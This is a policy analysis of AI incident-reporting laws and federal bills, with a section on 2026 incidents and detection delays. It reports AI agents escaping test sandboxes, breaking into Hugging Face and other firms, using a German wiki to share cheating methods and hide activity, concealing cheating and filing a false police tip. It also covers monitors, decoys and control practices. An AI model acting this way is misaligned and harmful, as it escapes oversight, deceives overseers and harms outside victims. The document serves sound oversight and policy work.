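| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
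| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

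The American fines are small for companies of this size. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The text that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The fines for failing to report also apply only to large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up below that threshold that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but these fines do not apply to it.

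### When the clock starts

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer notices odd activity on its servers on 1 March 2027. By 5 March, it has good evidence that somebody stole a model and used it to injure people. It finishes its investigation and confirms this on 19 March.

In Illinois the report is due on 8 March, because the evidence of 5 March supports a reasonable belief. New York's 72 hours run from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, and the statute has no rule for which prevails. The deadline is probably 8 March, but a developer could argue for 22 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word, so the deadline could be 20 March or 3 April. A slow investigation could therefore extend the deadline in California but not in Illinois.

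The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police rather than the office that collects AI reports, and the developer must still report to that office by the main deadline.

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, which may be very little. In the insurance example, Amazon or the software firm would see evidence of anything reportable before Anthropic did, but the state laws don't require either to report it unless it is also the model's developer. Members of the public may file reports, but they would have to know the office exists. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told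 a government agency. For AI, the company nearest the customer is usually the application provider. Requiring application providers to pass serious complaints to the developer would trigger the deadline in many cases the developer would otherwise not hear about.

### What the report contains and who sees it

California and New York ask for four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois requires the first three from developers, and its reporting form must have room for the fourth. None of the three states asks for the model's version, the number of people affected, the logs or the developer's remedy. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

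Wei and Heim recommend reporting severe incidents in phases, with a brief notice first and the results of an investigation later. The state laws provide for the brief notice but leave the later reporting voluntary. The EU Code also calls for the chain of events, a root cause analysis and a final report once the incident is over.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California and Illinois may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York may pass them to other government bodies. Each state must produce a yearly summary with names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the agencies will have trouble writing an informative summary that doesn't reveal which companies it describes.

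The agencies must review what developers send them, but the reporting sections do not give them power to make a developer fix or withdraw a model.

### Two federal bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. In his office's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he argued that the United States has no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists the bill as H.R. 9477 with one sponsor and gives its last recorded step as referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

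The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, or less if serious harm was imminent or under way. It would require more detail than the state laws do, including any known attacker, the weakness the attacker used and any safeguard that failed, and developers would have to send updates as they learned more. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent reports within 48 hours. Fines could reach $2 million per day of violation, but the government could not use a report to regulate or penalize the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty.

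Moran's list also includes model capabilities, whether or not they have been used. A developer would report evidence that a model could seriously help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or that it can speed up AI research in ways that might threaten national security. Read literally, these clauses could require a report on nearly every new frontier model, so they might work more like a registration scheme than incident reporting.

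The FRONTIER Act comes from Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the larger draft described earlier. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and referred to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees. The bill allows 72 hours for a report, down from 15 days in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the change.

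The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

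The FRONTIER Act would probably start producing data sooner than Moran's bill. It defines its models and incidents in the statute, so the Commerce Department would only have to open a channel for reports, within 180 days. Moran's bill applies to "covered" models, which the department would first have to define by consulting experts and writing rules. It would also have 180 days for this, but such deadlines can slip, as happened with CIRCIA, the cyberattack reporting law.

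### The words that trigger a report

The three state laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four triggers:

1. Someone gains access to, alters or copies a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
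4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

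The FRONTIER Act has the same four triggers but removes the injury requirement from the first and third. Three invented cases illustrate the large practical difference this makes.

**Stolen weights.** Hackers copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model. This is a serious security breach because they can now run the model without any safeguards, but none of the three states requires a report because nobody has died or been injured yet. The second trigger doesn't apply either, because the model itself did nothing. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours to report the theft. Moran's bill would also cover it, along with failed attempts that had a credible chance of success. The EU Code lists the copying of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

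**Dangerous medical advice.** Suppose a popular chatbot tells thousands of people with a common heart condition to double their medication, and 60 of them end up in intensive care. That is enough victims to pass the catastrophic threshold, but bad advice is not a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act therefore do not cover it, unless a court stretched "loss of control" to include a model that is simply wrong. Moran's bill would not cover it either, although the Secretary could add it by rulemaking. In the EU, serious harm to even one person's health is a serious incident. A signatory of the Code would have 15 days to report it, or 10 if somebody died. The developer would first need reason to think its model was involved, which is hard to know when the patients are treated in different hospitals.

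In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to repair software. The agent finds another firm's password, logs in and changes files, and an engineer later reverses the changes. Nobody is hurt. The state laws would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer's monitoring and shown increased catastrophic risk. Deceiving the customer would not count. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report, since this looks like loss of control, but the bill does not define that term. Moran's bill is clearer because it lists attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The EU Code would cover the case only if the break-in amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach.

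| Case | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Moran bill | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, no injury | No | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 7 days | Yes, 5 days |
| Bad medical advice, 60 seriously ill | No | No | No, unless Commerce adds it | Yes, 15 days |
| Agent breaks into another firm's system, no injury | Usually no | Probably, 72 hours | Yes, 7 days | Only if the breach is serious |

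The state laws do not require a report in any of the three cases as described. Wei and Heim use an example from data protection to show how much such wording matters. Some states exempted companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The injury requirement may likewise lead companies not to report stolen weights, because a thief's later use of a model is hard to trace to the theft.

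These laws can apply before a model is released. The state definitions cover frontier models in general, and the report form covers internal use. The theft in the first case would be reportable even before the model's release if it led to an injury. Testing is only partly covered. The deception trigger excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer need not report deception that a test was meant to provoke, but the exclusion would not apply to deception of the developer in other kinds of test. Moran's exclusion is narrower and does not apply if the behavior in the test suggests that the model would do the same in real use. Coverage during training is less certain, since the state laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model halfway through training may not have reached that number. The EU Code covers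 a model's whole life cycle, whereas Article 73 applies to systems already on the market.

### Should the laws cover near-misses?

Near-misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate in their review puts near-misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. If the ratio for AI were that high, a law that covered only harm would miss more than 99% of the events an agency could learn from. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, but the case for reporting near-misses holds whatever the ratio, because the events in the state definition are so extreme that an agency might wait years for the first one.

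Two objections to compulsory near-miss reporting are that near-misses are hard to define and that agencies could receive too many reports. A harm event leaves a victim or a damaged system, but identifying a near-miss requires judging what might have happened. When rules on which safety documents to hand over were unclear, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety, and Wei and Heim expect vague thresholds to encourage the same conduct in AI. If the threshold is too low, agencies will receive more reports than they can handle. Most near-miss systems in other industries are voluntary for these reasons, and specialists agree that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near-misses.

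Moran's bill would require a developer to report a serious event that was reasonably likely but did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" it had in place. For example, a developer would have to report a case where its model gave a user working instructions for a weapon and the user lost interest, but not one where its filter blocked the answer. This keeps the number of reports down but excludes the cases that would show how often a safeguard is the last thing preventing a disaster. Developers would still have to decide what was "reasonably likely", and so would be judging their own conduct.

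The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty. Theft of weights is a near-miss from the public's point of view, but establishing whether it occurred doesn't require guessing what would have followed. An agent's unauthorized login to an outside system could trigger a report in the same way. A law could require reports of a list of such events without much argument over what the list means. The list would miss unfamiliar kinds of near-miss, for which a voluntary channel may work better.

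### Lesser harms, smaller developers and open models

SB 53's opening section states that the law is aimed at the "very most advanced" systems and spares smaller companies. This is a reasonable way to start, because frontier developers have the staff to comply and a state emergency office could not process every complaint about a chatbot. Courts and consumer protection agencies also already handle many lesser harms.

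But those institutions usually see one victim at a time, and the 60 patients in the second case might live in 20 states. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, which also harm scattered people through long supply chains. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centers report those harms. Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting channels for different groups, just as the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programs for different kinds of aviation worker. Requiring an immediate report of every minor harm would be excessive. A more practical rule would require developers to report immediately when they learn that their model has contributed to several similar serious injuries, and to submit regular totals for everything smaller.

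The threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes smaller models, while the EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that figure. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any change would require the legislature to act. The FRONTIER Act is more rigid in one respect, because it would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Moran's capability thresholds could follow the technology more closely, but they would face the measurement problems that led Leicht to reject such triggers.

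Reporting is also difficult for open-weight models because the person with a duty to report usually lacks the evidence. If someone downloads a frontier model and runs it at home, the developer has no logs and may never hear of an incident. Someone who retrains the model slightly, perhaps to remove its safeguards, is not a frontier developer under the state laws, which count only people who used the full amount of computing themselves. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department cover those who substantially modify a model. This would help with companies that sell altered versions of open models, but not with anonymous users who have bad intentions, because they will not file reports.

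### One report or five

From January 2027, a developer with a qualifying incident may have to notify California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator and two Illinois bodies, plus the EU's AI Office if it also operates in Europe. Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the three states use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework.

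On incident reporting, the second view is more convincing. The triggers match almost word for word, so a developer has to decide only once whether an event qualifies. A developer that meets the Illinois deadline will also meet the others. It must still send nearly the same short report to four American recipients. This burden could grow, because a fourth state might choose different triggers and a report filed under one law does not count under the others.

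Each state law lets a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, once the state has designated that rule. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits. Congress could therefore remove most of the duplication by passing a strict enough reporting law, without blocking any state law. However, the agencies in California and New York may decline to designate the federal rule.

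### The argument over federal preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the June draft's three-year block on state laws seemed to leave states free to regulate the use of AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk.

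Supporters such as Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, want uniform standards rather than a patchwork of fifty states, according to a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Collecting incident reports in one place also makes practical sense. A stolen model is a national security matter, and an analyst who sees every report can notice that two developers have suffered the same attack. The federal reporting triggers are broader than the states', as the case of stolen weights shows. State attorneys general who opted in would still get the reports and could sue developers that failed to file them. California would arguably learn more under the FRONTIER Act than under its own law.

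Opponents point first to Congress's record. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. According to IAPP, the White House has tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements in any form.

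States have also been much faster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois bill was inactive for a year before a senator filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. By 29 May, the Senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The duty to report will apply less than eight months after that first amendment. Illinois could move this quickly partly because it copied a definition that California had already fought over, and partly because the statute sets the triggers and deadlines, so developers do not have to wait for an agency to write them.

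A second objection is that an early national standard could become permanent. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act, which came later, would partly address this by requiring yearly audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats California's law as an experiment whose results could inform federal policy. California's first incident summary is not due until January 2027, so if Congress overrode the state laws this winter, it would do so before seeing any of those results.

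Section 9 would bar states from making developers report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a much wider category than the incidents the bill covers. In the case of the medical chatbot, the federal government would not require the developer to report, and states would not be allowed to require it. States could still address the problem in some ways, by regulating application providers, protecting children and enforcing their general consumer laws. But the developer might be the only company able to see that 60 patients had used the same model.

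The other problem is timing. The ban on state rules appears to start when the president signs the bill, but the federal reporting channel could open up to 180 days later, or later still if the Commerce Department misses its deadline. During that period, no American law might require developers to report critical safety incidents. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps state reporting requirements in force until the federal channel opens. It could fix the first problem by limiting preemption to incidents that developers must report federally. With both changes, developers would still get the uniform rules they want for those incidents once the federal channel opens.

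## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about detection and delay

Almost all of these deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. In several of the best-documented incidents of 2026, developers took weeks or months to learn of the problem. The total delay has three parts. Detection delay runs from the event until the developer notices it, notification delay from detection until the developer tells the people affected, and disclosure delay from notification until the public learns of it.

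### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. They were not supposed to have internet access during the tests, but they got online and searched for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

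Warning signs had appeared two months earlier. In May, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) began leaving messages for each other on one of OpenAI's internal servers during training, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the people on call decided the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. The leaders who dealt with the crash had not realized that agents were using the server to communicate, or why that mattered.

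The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, over activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI learned its models were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

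Detection took eight days from the break-in, and notification and disclosure took one day each. These figures make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because its staff had seen agents getting online without permission more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Several people had each seen part of the problem, but it seems nobody put the parts together in time.

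The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic contacted the three organizations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. It published its report on 30 July.

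### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In late May, agents that appeared to belong to OpenAI began using it as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and hide their activity. They made more than 15,000 edits. When a moderator started removing pages in June, the agents created backups, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* in Outlook Business. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized AI activity. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September.

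By then OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks, and its executives had decided to keep quiet, according to the Reuters account in Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It is unclear whether the company told the people who run the wiki. Detection was slow in this case too, but even after OpenAI knew about the episode, it decided that the episode did not meet its standard for disclosure.

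### The visa applications and the police tip

In October, Anthropic reported a batch of less serious cases, some of which involved government websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was testing a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications in all, which the department did not process because they were all incomplete.

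Accounts conflict on when the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), on a conservative opinion site, cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic discovered the government cases in late September. The company told the State Department on 8 October and published its report the next day.

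The dates for the police tip are much clearer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area. The site's spam filter caught the tip, so no detective read it.

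According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and both made the incident public on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| Case | Detection delay | Notification delay | Disclosure delay | Who noticed first |
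|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days from the break-in | 1 day | 1 day | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Up to about 3 months | 3 days | 3 days | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| German wiki | Unclear, probably weeks or months | Unclear | Researchers disclosed it first | A site moderator |
| Visa applications | Between 1 and 13 months, as accounts differ | About 10 days | 1 day | Anthropic |
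| Police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days | Anthropic |

### How much a reporting deadline would have helped

Suppose a law sets a deadline that starts at discovery, and a company would otherwise take longer than the law allows. The time until the affected party hears is then

detection delay + the shorter of (notification delay, legal deadline)

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police, so they heard after 81 days. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have reduced this to 75 days, and an instant report to 72. A 15-day deadline, like California's, would have made no difference. If Anthropic had checked the records of such tests every week, the police would have heard within 16 days, even with the same nine-day delay in telling them.

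This calculation overstates how much the existing laws would help, because they require reports to state agencies rather than to victims and probably would not cover a false tip that injured nobody. Anthropic's three break-ins follow the same pattern. The earliest went undetected for about three months, and the company then took three days to contact the victims.

Deadlines still matter when a company would rather stay silent, as OpenAI did about the wiki, if the legal definition covers the case. Prompt notice also matters to a victim that doesn't know somebody has its passwords. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent broke into a government health portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached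 three companies. Organizations often delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim notified this late may have little evidence left.

A deadline that starts at discovery could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic's review of old test runs brought it bad publicity and a critical letter from a congressman, and under a broader law it would also have created legal duties. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review their test records at regular intervals. It could also start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, that might have been 27 June, when responders had already traced suspicious activity to the agents. But lawyers could argue at length over what those responders should have understood.

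### Why monitoring customers' use would have missed these events

All of these events happened during training or testing, although for the wiki this is an inference from the agents' messages, which concerned the kinds of problems that developers use to train and test models. Monitoring how customers use released models would have missed them. The police tip came from an internal run of a model that had already been released. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) introduced that model nine months before the tip. A rule that covered only unreleased models would therefore have missed the tip as well.

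Developers often turn off safeguards during hacking tests to measure what a model can do. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the three break-ins. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim while the company withholds its logs. If the companies are right, they monitored their models least closely during testing, when the models had the fewest restrictions.

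Monitoring these earlier stages could cut detection delay from months to seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes an automated filter that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If Anthropic had had such a filter in April, it might have prevented the first of its break-ins instead of learning about it in July.

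Earlier monitoring can also reveal trends. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe their surroundings had both become more common during training. If OpenAI had charted either one at the time, it might have noticed the problem before anyone outside the company was affected. But OpenAI had since improved its detection software using what it learned from the incident, and the software it had in May might not have shown the trends as clearly.

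The same investigation found a warning sign that developers can detect without new technology. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. A developer could therefore start by checking the longest runs on tasks that no model has solved.

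Every monitor misses some incidents because people have to choose what it checks. The false tip was already five days old when Anthropic began its July review. The company first searched hacking tests in which internet access should have been off, but the tip came from a test in which the model was allowed online, so Anthropic found it only after widening the search. The filter Anthropic built in August might not have stopped the tip, since the model was not trying to escape and its internet access was expected.

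It is also unclear whether the law covers internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the breach, even though the EU's Code of Practice is meant to cover a model's whole life cycle.

### What the published cases say about frequency

The published cases show what can happen but not how often. The number of reports depends on how hard companies look and what they choose to publish, so a developer with no published incidents may have had none or may not have searched. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, but its author's own tally exceeds 80 documented cases.

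Anthropic's July review comes closest to giving an incident rate. The three break-ins involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the review covered only hacking tests in which the model could have got online, and Anthropic's wider search later found other, less serious cases. Casar asked which models, test types and dates the 141,006 runs included, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. This rate also cannot be applied to customers' use, where different safeguards are running and people rarely ask the model to break into something. To estimate frequency, a regulator would need to ask how many runs a company had searched and how, as well as how many incidents it found.

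### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In September OpenAI published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), employees can flag a possible incident to the company's safety and alignment teams, which decide whether to make it public. The process is meant to let the company disclose an incident before it fully understands what happened. OpenAI puts incidents that involve outside parties, such as the Hugging Face incident, in a separate category for more complex investigations.

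The framework came with six reports on models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them, and used websites or software repositories to communicate. During training, one unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the framework appeared. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not a complete account and did not show how common such behavior was.

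This was an improvement on the company's earlier practice, because the wiki episode had fallen outside its criteria for disclosure. But OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and it has reasons to be careful about what it admits. Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a candid report as evidence. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

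### The White House demands immediate disclosure

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology, which the administration now calls "super intelligence", or SI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. On 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the government cases, the Force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence.

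PJ Media observed that the statement named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. The government also made the demand before it had a process for receiving the reports. Several days later, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design one. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, or by about 1 February 2027. Even if companies comply fully, the demand can shorten only the delay after they detect an incident.

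### The federal practices on control incidents

On 16 October NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out their two main definitions. A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

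"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the practices treat this as a different kind of problem. An event can count even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. By contrast, the working definition that NIST officials had presented five months earlier in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) included malfunctions only if they caused harm.

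The difference matters for Hugging Face because, under the October definition, OpenAI arguably had a control incident by 26 May, when agents got online without permission during training runs. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, the government could have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. But staff would still have had to recognize the activity as "significant", which they failed to do at the time. The visa applications also seem to fit the definition. The police tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms. The answer depends on whether inventing a witness statement broke an implicit rule and whether one message was significant.

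Unlike reporting deadlines, the practices directly address slow detection. They advise developers to monitor agents' actions and written reasoning, place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and shut down suspicious runs automatically. Before restarting, developers should check that their improved controls would have caught the original incident. They should also tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the NSA and CAISI (now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

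TechRadar criticizes the practices for addressing the companies that run the agents and offering little to the organizations those agents may attack. The practices have no direct legal force, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If that happens, a developer that ignored them could be held liable after an incident even without a new law.

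In November NIST published the findings of a May workshop on AI incidents attended by more than 400 people. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that ordinary security monitoring may not detect unauthorized actions by agents, and asked for common reporting formats and clearer contract terms on who must notify whom. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, and to set up a group where organizations can compare what they have learned. The findings appeared six months after the workshop, whereas the three agencies published their practices 87 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

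## Regular reports from developers on use and misuse

An agency can learn little from a count of incidents unless it knows how much people use the models and for what. Ten cases of bad medical advice would be alarming from a model that answers a thousand medical questions a month, but much less so from one that answers a hundred million. Developers could supply usage figures in regular reports, and some already publish a few. But these reports describe customers' use of released products, so they would not have covered the break-ins of 2026.

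### Summarizing conversations that nobody reads

Developers store huge numbers of conversations and have good reasons not to read them. Users confide private matters, some of the content is distressing for reviewers, and no staff could keep up with millions of messages a day. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system that gives the reading to a language model. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns a sample of conversations into a list of common uses:

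1. **Extract features.** Software counts simple things, such as the number of turns in a conversation. A model answers questions such as "what task did the user ask for?" and leaves out private details.
2. **Group similar conversations.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups. Two people with the same spreadsheet problem end up together even if they described it in different words.
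3. **Describe the groups.** A model looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of "too few".
5. **Audit for personal data.** A model grades each summary from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for general details only. Clio removes the groups that would give private information away, including anything that identifies a business of 15 people.

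Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It identified the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the resulting groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

At that price a sample of a million costs about $500, which is ample for measuring common uses. If a share p of all conversations concerns some topic, the 95% margin of error in a random sample of n conversations is

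1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

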